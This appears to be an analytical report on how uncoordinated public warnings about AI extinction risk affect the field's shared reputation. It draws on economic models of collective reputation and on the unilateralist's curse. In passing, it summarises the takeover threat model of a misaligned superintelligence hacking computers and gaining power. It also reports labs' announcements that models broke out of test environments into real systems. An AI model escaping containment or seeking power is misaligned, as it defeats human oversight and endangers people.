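# Uncoordinated public warnings about AI extinction risk and the reputation they share

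## What is the problem with everyone warning about AI in their own way?

Since 2014, scientists, campaigners, technology executives and politicians have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Most of them decided on their own when to speak and what to say. But listeners tend to treat them as one camp, so one person's letter or article can affect how people receive the others' warnings.

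A White House press briefing on 30 March 2023 is a good example. That week the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter to ask AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for *TIME*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had refused to sign because he thought the request was too weak; he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter after a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A moment later Jean-Pierre replied, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." The signatories had no say in Yudkowsky's article, but she responded as if they had written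 it.

### The claim and the people who make it

People who warn about extinction argue that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and that these companies expect AI to do more and more of the work of improving itself. Nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. They say a system with other goals, able to break into any computer and to acquire money and power, might be impossible to stop, and everyone might die as a result. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, expects systems with those abilities soon, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly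 agreed with Coxon and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

People who accept the argument disagree widely about the odds. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but for an AI-driven catastrophe, which need not kill everybody. People also use different terms. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans, while "existential risk", which many of them prefer, often also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some reject the whole idea. Philip Ball,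 in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

People who warn publicly about AI extinction risk have little else in common. Some are academics, such as Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) quotes an article Bengio published in *TIME* the week Coxon resigned, which argues that it is "not too late" to take a safer path. Some belong to campaign groups such as PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, or have gone on hunger strike outside a laboratory's offices, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. Others work for the companies they are warning about, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose appeal for a slower pace is reported in CBS News'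 *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. BetaKit also reports that politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have introduced legislation to ban the development of superintelligent AI. In this report, "the field" means everyone publicly identified with concern about AI extinction risk, including researchers, campaigners, funders and worried laboratory staff.

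No organisation speaks for the field, and it is hard to see how one could when its members want different things. Some want a six-month pause, others an indefinite halt or a treaty, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies requested government support for tools to pace development. Members also accuse one another. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, led a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories.

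People who warn about AI disagree on whether to build a movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they share one overall goal, and wondered whether people worried about AI could settle on one. The writer Anton Leicht would rather they did not try, because a popular campaign "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* advertised its 10 November 2026 issue with the words "AI safety advocates clash over strategy". So in March 2023, nobody could answer for both the Future of Life Institute's letter and Yudkowsky's article.

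### Gains, losses and audiences

Uncoordinated advocacy is a public statement that a person or group makes without the agreement of others it will affect. A letter with thousands of signatures can be uncoordinated, just as one person's post can. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the pause letter's signatories at over 30,000 and describes deeply felt criticism from another group of researchers, who work on harms that AI already causes and thought the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention. The term does not imply blame, and an employee who resigns in protest may have good reasons not to circulate a draft of their statement first. Uncoordinated advocacy is a problem partly because audiences apply what they believe about a group (its collective reputation) to members they cannot tell apart. It is also a problem because, where anyone can act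 alone, the person most optimistic about an action decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Another problem is framing, the terms in which an audience first understands an issue. People have framed AI risk in terms of killer robots, a pause and a race. Speakers have less control over the frame than over their own words. At the 2023 briefing, the reporter first asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre answered with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House had published the previous October, and so framed the letter as a matter of safety, civil rights and civil liberties. The reporter later asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Nobody mentioned the six-month pause that the letter had asked for.

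Mobilisation gain is the attention, support, recruits, money or policy action that an episode brings and that would not have come otherwise. Credibility loss is a fall in an audience's willingness to believe the field, or to work with it, that would not have happened without the episode. These definitions exclude much of what people usually count. A hundred million views are a gain only to the extent that the viewers would not have heard the same warning elsewhere a month later. Mockery counts as a loss only if it comes from, or persuades, people who would otherwise have listened. Willingness to believe and willingness to cooperate can also differ. A legislator may privately find the argument sound and still not want to appear beside the people making it.

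One episode can easily produce both, because several audiences hear it and want different things from it. Most of the public can't check a technical forecast, so people go by who is speaking and look for something to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Emily Forlini (2026) recalls that after Coxon's resignation a friend, an arts reporter in local news, asked whether she had any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse "and what to do about it". Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, thought this was the right question and found no answer in what Coxon had written.

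Forlini's complaint has more force with officials (legislators, regulators and their advisers), because they need something they can put into a law or a treaty. Coxon named no project to shut down, no executive to remove and no bill to pass. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz still called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, so a vague warning can evidently get some officials' attention. But the vagueness may limit what officials do next.

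Machine-learning researchers build and study these systems, so they can judge more of the argument for themselves. They also staff the laboratories and advise governments, so their scorn would be damaging. Bristow and colleagues collect sceptics' objections, including that people who warn of extinction give probabilities without evidence and do not describe how it would happen. They also caution against picturing two hostile camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction. Researchers disagree along many other lines too, and the two supposed camps support many of the same policies.

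The other audiences hear most warnings through journalists, who are an audience too. A reporter, for example, set Yudkowsky's article beside the pause letter. Journalists also have to decide how to treat claims they cannot check, and they do so differently. Axios wrote that the Anthropic researchers' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and, in the same report, that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Axios also reported critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the biggest firms. Outsiders' warnings do not attract suspicion about motive in the same way.

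### The episodes, 2014 to November 2026

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. The list is longer if it includes warnings from outside the laboratories and from earlier years.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warn in *The Independent* against dismissing the risks of superintelligent AI |
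| October 2014 | Elon Musk compares developing AI to "summoning the demon" |
| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter on research to keep AI safe and beneficial |
| July 2015 | A second letter from the institute calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| March 2023 | The institute's pause letter asks laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months |
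| March 2023 | Yudkowsky calls in *TIME* for an indefinite, worldwide halt |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about AI risk |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI, and Leike criticises its safety culture |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
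| September 2025 | Activists hold hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril" |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" |
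| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown of AI development |
| 18 November 2026 | The Center for AI Safety leads the "MisAnthropic Statement", a day before Anthropic's shares go on public sale |

Showing what each of these episodes changed requires naming an audience and something measurable about it, such as the share of the public that is worried, whether a committee took up a bill, or how many researchers joined the field or began to avoid it. It also requires a measurement from before the episode, because a poll taken only afterwards can't show a change.

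It is hard to know what would have happened without a particular warning, because warnings often arrive when other things are already pushing opinion the same way. Attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, but chief executives of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in those same days. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he made what Lichtenberg calls a nearly identical complaint, which drew 6.1 million views, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. The message can hardly explain a gap that size. Lichtenberg attributes it to timing, since Americans had turned against new data centres by September 2026. Huamani mentions another possible cause, which is that over the summer both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of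 test environments and into real computer systems. Without Coxon's post, a public in that mood might well have responded to some other trigger.

Claims that one warning harmed another should also be tested by asking what would have happened without it. At the 2023 briefing, Jean-Pierre had already responded to the pause letter by pointing to the Blueprint and "a comprehensive process" before the reporter mentioned Yudkowsky. His prediction drew laughter and the same answer, and she thanked the reporter "for the drama" only as she moved on to other questions. So Yudkowsky's article does not seem to have deprived the letter's signatories of anything the White House would otherwise have offered them that afternoon. It may still have lowered the opinion that officials watching the briefing had of the letter. To find out, one would need to know what those officials thought of the letter the day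 before, and how their opinion would have changed if nobody had mentioned Yudkowsky.

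## How can one person's words change how others are heard?

An official who read the pause letter one day and heard a reporter quote Yudkowsky the next might think less of the letter's signatories, even though she had learned nothing new about them. Economists have studied this reaction since the 1990s, mostly in industries where one firm's accident or fraud costs its competitors money. Their models suggest that the reaction can be sensible when she cannot easily check each signatory for herself.

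### How newcomers inherit a bad name

*A Theory of Collective Reputations*, by the economist Jean Tirole (1996), was the first attempt to model the idea formally. In the model, a group's reputation is the average of its members' past behavior, and it matters only because outsiders see each member's past imperfectly. If outsiders saw it perfectly, they would judge each person individually and ignore the group, while members whose past was completely hidden would have no selfish reason to behave well.

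In Tirole's 1993 working paper of the same title, a buyer meets a seller in each period and decides whether to offer the seller a valuable job or a lesser one, where cheating would do less harm. Some sellers never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, cheat when they benefit from it. The buyer sometimes discovers that a seller has cheated before but often doesn't, so a seller with a clean record may still have cheated.

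Suppose that 40 of every 100 sellers are honest, 20 are cheats and 40 are opportunists, and that half of those who cheat have clean records. If the opportunists behave well, 80 trustworthy sellers and 10 undetected cheats have clean records, so a seller with a clean record has an 89% chance of dealing fairly. If the opportunists cheat, 40 honest sellers and 30 undetected cheats have clean records, and the chance falls to 57%. A buyer who needs to be 75% sure will offer a seller with a clean record the valuable job only in the first case. Either situation can sustain itself. When buyers trust clean records, opportunists have a reason to keep theirs clean. When buyers don't, honesty earns nothing extra, so opportunists cheat and the buyers' distrust is justified.

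Tirole then asks what happens if a well-behaved group has one bad period, perhaps because the gain from cheating is briefly enormous. The sellers who cheated now have a record of it and little reason to reform. Buyers cannot tell how long a seller has been around, so they also suspect new sellers who have never cheated. If that suspicion would take long enough to fade, a newcomer does better by cheating from the start, and the next arrivals face the same choice. In Tirole's phrase, new members suffer from "an original sin of their elders" long after the elders have gone. A one-period crackdown may not help, because sellers go back to cheating as soon as it ends. Tirole offers this as an example rather than a general law, and his published article also derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

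For people who warn about AI, the equivalent of cheating might be overstating their certainty to get attention. A careful researcher who first speaks up in 2026 is addressing people who have heard twelve years of warnings and may not remember who gave which. If those listeners discount everything that people in the field say, the researcher gains little by being careful.

But Tirole's model fits AI warnings only loosely. The warnings are public, and anyone can easily look up what Hinton or Bengio has said. Listeners lump people together because they don't take the time to check. Many people who warn would also be careful whether or not it benefited them, like Tirole's honest sellers. So it seems plausible that newcomers inherit suspicion, but much less plausible that they all respond by exaggerating.

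### What happens to the neighbours after an accident

In 2002 the management scholars Barnett, King and Lenox argued that firms share a "reputation commons" when one firm's actions change how observers judge its rivals. The name comes from the common pasture that herders ruin by each grazing too many animals. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King tested whether whole industries share a reputation in this way.

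Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Using a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations, they measured how the share prices of companies not at fault moved over the five days after each accident. In the early 1980s, the average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and over the next five years the average loss was about 1.1%. After 1989, when the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, the loss was negligible.

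Ordinary accidents did more than three times as much damage to bystanders after Bhopal as before it. The catastrophe had changed what people took a small accident to mean. If warnings about AI work similarly, the harm a foolish one does depends on what the audience has already heard. A wild forecast that would have gone unnoticed in 2013 could do harm once a famous one has made the field look silly.

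It is less clear why Responsible Care helped. It reduced the harm that an accident at a member's plant did to the whole industry, but it protected members no better than other firms when somebody else had an accident. Barnett and King think openness explains this, because people who have toured a plant and heard about its risks learn less from an accident there. Earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution any faster than non-members, so the industry may have repaired its reputation without much improving its conduct. The accidents explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in share prices, which is unsurprising because so much else moves them. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal accounted for the result and found no sign that they did.

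Consumers have punished bystanders much more heavily. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Volkswagen's 2015 scandal over cheating on emissions tests cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) examines Chinese dairy exports after a contamination scandal in 2008. Firms with no contamination suffered 64% as much as the guilty ones, and firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms.

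These effect sizes probably don't carry over to AI warnings, because a car buyer who distrusts German manufacturers can buy a Japanese car, whereas an official who distrusts the field has no other field to turn to for advice on extinction. But some of the dairy study's other findings might. Bai and colleagues found that the scandal did less damage in countries where people knew more about who was involved, and that new firms were more vulnerable than established ones. By analogy, somebody else's bad article should hurt Hinton less than it would hurt an unknown doctoral student. Official clearance didn't help the innocent dairies, which suggests that researchers may not protect themselves much by saying they have no connection to whoever wrote the article.

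### Judging by the average, the worst or the most visible

How much one speaker can damage the others' reputation depends on how listeners judge a group from its members. In Tirole's model, buyers judge a group by the average of its members. If listeners to AI warnings do the same, one bad article among thousands of sober statements hardly matters, and the field becomes less vulnerable to any one speaker as it grows. Yudkowsky alone could barely have moved an average that included the pause letter's thousands of signatories.

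The opposite advice follows if people judge a group by its worst member. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argue that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on whoever contributes least. They studied the European chlorine industry, whose companies worked together to restore their reputation after critics accused them of being unsafe. One careless company could undo the work of all the others, and extra effort by the best company could not make up for it.

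If people judge the field by its least careful member, its reputation is more at risk as it grows. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance in any year of saying something absurd that gets widely reported. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 members and 63% with 100, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. More careful statements from everyone else would not help. The only remedy would be to restrain the least careful member, and nobody in the field has the power to do that.

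It makes sense to judge chlorine producers by the worst of them, because a single leak can kill. Listeners have less reason to judge people who warn about AI so strictly, because a silly article does no such harm. Politicians may be the exception, because they could worry less about whether the field is right on average than about which of its members a hostile journalist will ask them to defend.

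Most people probably judge a group by its most visible member. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite psychological research which found that striking events weigh too heavily in people's impressions of a group because extreme cases come to mind easily. Their example is the energy industry, whose reputation index fell by 25% after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, although the accident was BP's alone.

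If people judge the field by whoever is most visible, its reputation depends mostly on who that is and little on how many careful people are in it. Far more people saw Coxon's post than Leike's similar complaint, so people who judge this way get their opinion of the field mostly from Coxon. A sober, famous scientist could raise the standing of people they have never met. A reckless celebrity could lower it, though the contrast might instead make moderates look more reasonable, which is one form of the radical flank effect.

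Different audiences probably judge speakers differently. Machine-learning researchers know many of the speakers personally and can judge them one by one, while television viewers can't. So the same article might do no harm to the field's reputation at a technical conference but a good deal of harm on the evening news.

### How far should one absurd claim move a reasonable listener?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can put numbers on this. Suppose a listener thinks the field is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. She believes a reliable field has a 5% chance of producing an absurd claim in a given period, and an unreliable field a 20% chance. If she hears such a claim in that period, her probability that the field is reliable should fall from 50% to 20%.

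Imagine 2,000 fields like this one, half of them reliable. Of the 1,000 reliable fields, 50 produce an absurd claim, and of the 1,000 unreliable ones, 200 do. So out of 250 fields with an absurd claim only 50 are reliable, and her belief should fall from 50% to 20%:

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20

That is a large drop for one remark, but her reasoning is sound. Absurd claims are rare in reliable fields, so hearing one is strong evidence that the field is unreliable.

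The calculation assumes that the speaker belongs to the field. Suppose instead that she thinks there is only a 30% chance of this, and that people outside the field make such claims 10% of the time whether or not the field is reliable. If the field is reliable, the chance of hearing the claim is now 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.5%. If it is unreliable, the chance is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%. These chances are much closer together than 5% and 20%, so the claim is weaker evidence, and her belief that the field is reliable falls only to about 40% (8.5 divided by 21.5).

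The field therefore loses 30 points when the listener thinks the speaker belongs to it, and about 10 points when she mostly doesn't. For a listener who merges two sources as completely as Jean-Pierre did at the White House briefing, the loss is much closer to 30 points than to 10.

The effect also depends on how much the listener already trusts the field. Someone who is 95% sure that it is reliable should fall only to about 83% after a member makes an absurd claim. Someone who starts at 5% should fall to about 1%, which is hardly a change. Trust falls furthest among undecided people, who are usually the people a campaign is trying to reach. This might explain why advocates disagree so much about the damage from a given episode, since their friends are mostly convinced and their loudest critics never believed them.

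This calculation is weakest where it treats an absurd-sounding claim as a sign of unreliability. The 5% and 20% are the listener's assumptions, and she may be wrong about what reliable people would say. If superhuman AI really would kill everyone, a reliable field would say so quite often, and many people would find it absurd. A listener who allowed for that might change the rates to 15% and 20%, and her belief would then fall only from 50% to about 43%. Because the damage comes from the gap between the two rates, a field can limit it by explaining its conclusions before somebody states them bluntly on television. Barnett and King explain Responsible Care in a similar way, arguing that people who already understand a risk learn little from an accident. Polls and experiments would be needed to show whether real audiences have lowered their opinion of the field by anything like these amounts.

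### Could a shared name make people more careful?

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) shows that sharing a reputation can make people more careful, even though each bears only part of the harm from a mistake. It describes two drivers at a limousine company whose customers read reviews of recent rides before they pay. If the reviews name the driver, one with excellent reviews gains little from another good ride and may stop trying. If the reviews leave out the names, customers can never be as sure about either driver, so each good ride still improves their opinion. Sharing a reputation also keeps customers' opinion from sinking so low that a driver gives up.

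Each driver can also rely on the other's efforts instead of making their own, and is more tempted to do so the more they care about the distant future. So a shared name tends to help when people care mostly about the near future. Neeman and colleagues find that it works best where good work takes specialised knowledge that customers already expect most sellers to have. In a 2016 draft of the same paper, they describe a case that looks more like AI warnings, where the main concern is to avoid obvious failures and the group starts with a poor reputation. Someone whose forecast has failed badly might have no credibility left to protect on their own, but as a member of a group they still have some, because listeners think the other members may be competent.

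*The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) argues that a shared name can also help small producers who are too obscure to build a reputation alone. In the same way, an unknown researcher who warns about AI today may get a hearing partly because Hinton and Bengio have given similar warnings.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to the field. Prominent advocates do not write anonymously, so they keep their own reputations as well as the shared one, and many say they care about the very long term, where Neeman and colleagues expect free-riding to prevail. Still, the result undermines the assumption that the field would become more careful if everyone were judged separately, since a celebrated scientist with a secure personal reputation might well take more risks with it.

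Groups can also discipline their members. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, a laboratory experiment, volunteers played a game in which they decided whether to trust a stranger, knowing only the stranger's group. The threat of punishment by a player's own group was enough to discourage bad behaviour. Yue and Ingram describe how New York's banks protected their shared reputation during financial panics through a clearing house that could inspect its members and exclude those that behaved badly. People who warn about AI can and do criticise one another, but they cannot stop anyone else from warning about AI.

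### Where the pasture comparison breaks down

A good statement adds to a shared reputation, whereas herders who share a pasture can only use it up or leave it alone. Yue and Ingram stress that firms share the rewards of a good name as well as the penalties of a bad one. They note that when star chefs endorsed French nouvelle cuisine, traditional critics found it harder to dismiss the whole movement as abnormal.

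The Bayesian listener's trust can recover in the same way. Suppose she thinks that a reliable field makes an impressive forecast that comes true 40% of the time and an unreliable field does so 20% of the time. After the absurd claim cut her belief to 20%, one such forecast would raise it to 33% and a second to 50%. With these numbers, it takes two successful forecasts to make up for one absurd claim. A field that stayed silent to protect its reputation would also give up those gains.

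Unlike herders, or chemical companies that all want to avoid explosions, people who warn about AI also disagree about what counts as damage. Leicht expects it to come from a popular campaign, while someone with Yudkowsky's views could reasonably say that the pause letter did harm if it led officials to think six months might be enough. Each side can accuse the other of spoiling the shared reputation, and they have no measure, such as a share price, to settle the argument. This makes the problem harder than the one Responsible Care addressed, because a group cannot enforce a standard that its members do not agree on.

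Opponents also affect how warnings about AI are heard, and many of them would gain if the field looked foolish. A company that wants to avoid regulation, or a commentator who thinks the whole idea is nonsense, can pick the most extreme sentence anyone has written and present it as the field's position. If the public judges the field by its most visible member, opponents can influence who that is. They may also find ways to attack people who speak cautiously. Yue and Ingram report that activists often target the companies with the highest standards, because those are more likely to give in. Critics of AI warnings can similarly accuse cautious insiders of promoting their own product.

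The motives differ as well. A herder who adds one more cow gains by it and knows that the other herders will be worse off. Someone who publishes a frightening article about AI may enjoy the attention, but often believes the article will help everyone, including the colleagues who wish it hadn't been published. Appeals to stop being selfish will not persuade such a person, and neither will a promise to share the benefits of restraint, because they already think they are acting for the group. The disagreement is about whether they have judged the article's effects correctly.

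## Why might the most confident advocate speak for everyone?

Even if everyone who warned about AI meant well and judged equally well, harmful warnings would still appear too often, because it takes only one person to publish one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the example of wild rabbits in Australia in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, released some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

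### One is enough

Bostrom and colleagues imagine several people who share a goal, each of whom can take an action that affects it. Nobody knows the action's true value, which is the same whoever takes it. Each person estimates that value and acts if the estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A harmful action then goes ahead unless they all recognise that it is harmful. If each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

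Suppose that a dramatic public warning would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and that advocates' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An advocate will favour speaking only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. In a group of five, everyone will correctly stay silent 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so somebody speaks 58% of the time. With twenty advocates, that rises to 97%. But a majority of the five would favour speaking only 3% of the time.

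| Who decides | Chance that a warning worth −1 goes out | Chance that a warning worth +1 goes out |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99.99% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | Almost 100% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| All twenty must agree | Almost 0% | 3% |

The highest estimate in a group gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer. The most optimistic of five people overestimates by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by about 1.9. So the most optimistic of twenty advocates typically believes that a warning worth −1 is worth almost +0.9. If listeners take the warning as the field's opinion, that advocate has in effect spoken for the other nineteen, most of whom thought the warning was a mistake.

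Advocates are less likely to issue very harmful warnings. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of twenty advocates will favour speaking is about 3%. But if 1,000 people could each make the statement, the chance rises to 74%.

### When speaking is a good idea

Now suppose the warning is worth +1. Each advocate favours speaking 84% of the time, and the warning is withheld only if all five are too cautious, which happens about one time in 10,000. Useful warnings therefore almost always get out when everyone is free to speak, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse causes no problem for good initiatives.

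The curse alone therefore can't show that there is too much advocacy, because that also depends on how many of the warnings people consider are harmful. The curse only means that somebody will probably issue a given harmful warning. If every possible warning were worth either +1 or −1, five advocates who were each free to decide whether to speak would do more good than five who stayed silent, as long as more than about 37% of the possible warnings were useful. A majority vote would do even better unless about 95% or more of them were useful, but nobody in the field can hold a binding vote.

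Some people think the field says too little. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on an online forum, argues that many organisations censor themselves and that AI safety in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue mentioned "takeover". These figures suggest that officials seldom hear the argument, but they don't show that the next blunt statement would help. Some organisations may be silent because they correctly judge that speaking would do harm.

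### How well does the model fit public warnings?

A public warning is easier to counter than a release of rabbits because other people can answer it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that by the morning after Coxon announced his resignation, Hubinger had publicly replied that Coxon was correct. If Hubinger had thought Coxon was wrong, his rebuttal could have spread with the news. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, although people may waste effort undoing them or repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

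People also warn repeatedly, whereas in the model, once one person has acted, it makes no difference whether others do. A second warning about AI can strengthen the first, contradict it or bore people, so its value depends on what came before. Repetition should help advocates learn from mistakes, but only if they can tell which warnings did harm, and they rarely have the before-and-after measurements needed to do so.

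Many advocates read the same books and talk to one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A commenter on the post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that when most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement amounts to a single judgment. Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. If half the variance in each advocate's error is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of twenty advocates issues the harmful warning falls from 97% to about 65%. But shared errors also make the majority less reliable, and the chance that most of a group of five favour the harmful warning rises from 3% to about 11%.

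The model also considers only whether to speak, but much of a warning's effect comes from its wording and its author. An advocate who is right that the public should hear about extinction risk can still choose a phrase that makes it sound ridiculous. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, argues that people who misjudge whether to act will probably also carry out the action badly. People with poor judgment or a liking for risk will act alone more often, and people tend to overrate their own ideas. These tendencies make the curse worse than in the simple model, where everyone would carry out the action equally well.

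Many warnings need more than one willing person, since a letter needs signatories and an article needs an editor. The same essay describes a version of the curse in which any two people can act together. In the example above, requiring two willing advocates instead of one would cut the chance of the harmful warning from 58% to 18% in a group of five, but only from 97% to 85% in a group of twenty. Requiring a second signature is therefore a useful check in a small group, but it would do little in a field with thousands of members.

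The model fits worst where people want different things, because it assumes that a warning has one true value that everyone is trying to estimate. Yudkowsky and the organisers of the pause letter both wanted to prevent extinction, so their disagreement was at least partly about what would work. But someone who works mainly on the harms AI already causes may object to an extinction warning even if they agree with its supporters about its effects, because they value those effects differently. Averaging the two opinions would not reveal a true value that one side had missed. Calling the other side "unilateralist" in such a dispute can make a conflict of values look like an error of judgment.

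Institutions can also catch mistakes that individuals make. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016) argues that politics, courts, markets and universities often work well even though the people in them are biased. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually put it forward despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to find them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and says all three apply to future AI. By this reasoning, a company deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system should worry about the curse more than someone deciding whether to write an article about it, because editors, critics and legislators can all reject the article. Their scrutiny protects policy better than reputations, though, because a legislator who rejects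 a silly proposal may still remember who seemed to be behind it.

### Would sensible people hold back anyway?

The advocates Bostrom and colleagues describe are naive, because each acts on their own estimate of a warning's value without wondering why nobody else has acted. A more thoughtful advocate would realize that if she were the only person who wanted to publish, her estimate would probably be too high. She should therefore publish only if the warning looks clearly good, rather than just better than nothing.

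Bostrom and colleagues calculate how good an action should look before someone takes it, assuming that possible actions are worth zero on average and that their values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. When two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54. When four can, the threshold rises to 1. With four advocates, this stricter rule cuts the chance of a warning worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance of a warning worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. A little restraint from everyone would therefore prevent most of the harm while blocking few good warnings.

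*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, argues that the curse depends on a group's members being irrational, though people often present it as a danger to any well-meaning group. The reasoning comes from a 1998 study of juries by the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Suppose five advocates start out thinking that a warning is equally likely to help or harm, and each privately receives a clue that is right 75% of the time. An advocate whose clue is encouraging knows that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are following their clues, their silence means that all four clues were discouraging. The warning would then have less than a 4% chance of helping, so she should stay silent too.

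But the others can reason in the same way. If they would stay silent whatever their clues were, she learns nothing from their silence and should follow her own clue and publish. In one stable arrangement, advocates with a discouraging clue stay silent, and each advocate with an encouraging clue publishes only some of the time, about 15% when there are fifteen advocates. A harmful warning then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they are naive. The objection is right that disaster isn't inevitable, but 43% is still high. If the fifteen took a majority vote, they would approve a harmful warning less than 2% of the time.

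In practice, advocates don't decide at random whether to publish. They also rarely know how many others considered making the same statement and decided against it, so they usually can't work out how much to discount their own judgment. An employee thinking of resigning in protest, for example, can't easily count the colleagues who had the same idea and kept quiet.

Experiments suggest that people hold back somewhat, but usually not enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. In one of them, according to Baldava's computer simulation *Unilateralist*, a group opens box A unless any member chooses box B, and each member has a private clue about which box contains a reward. Across the experiments, people often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly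 better, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

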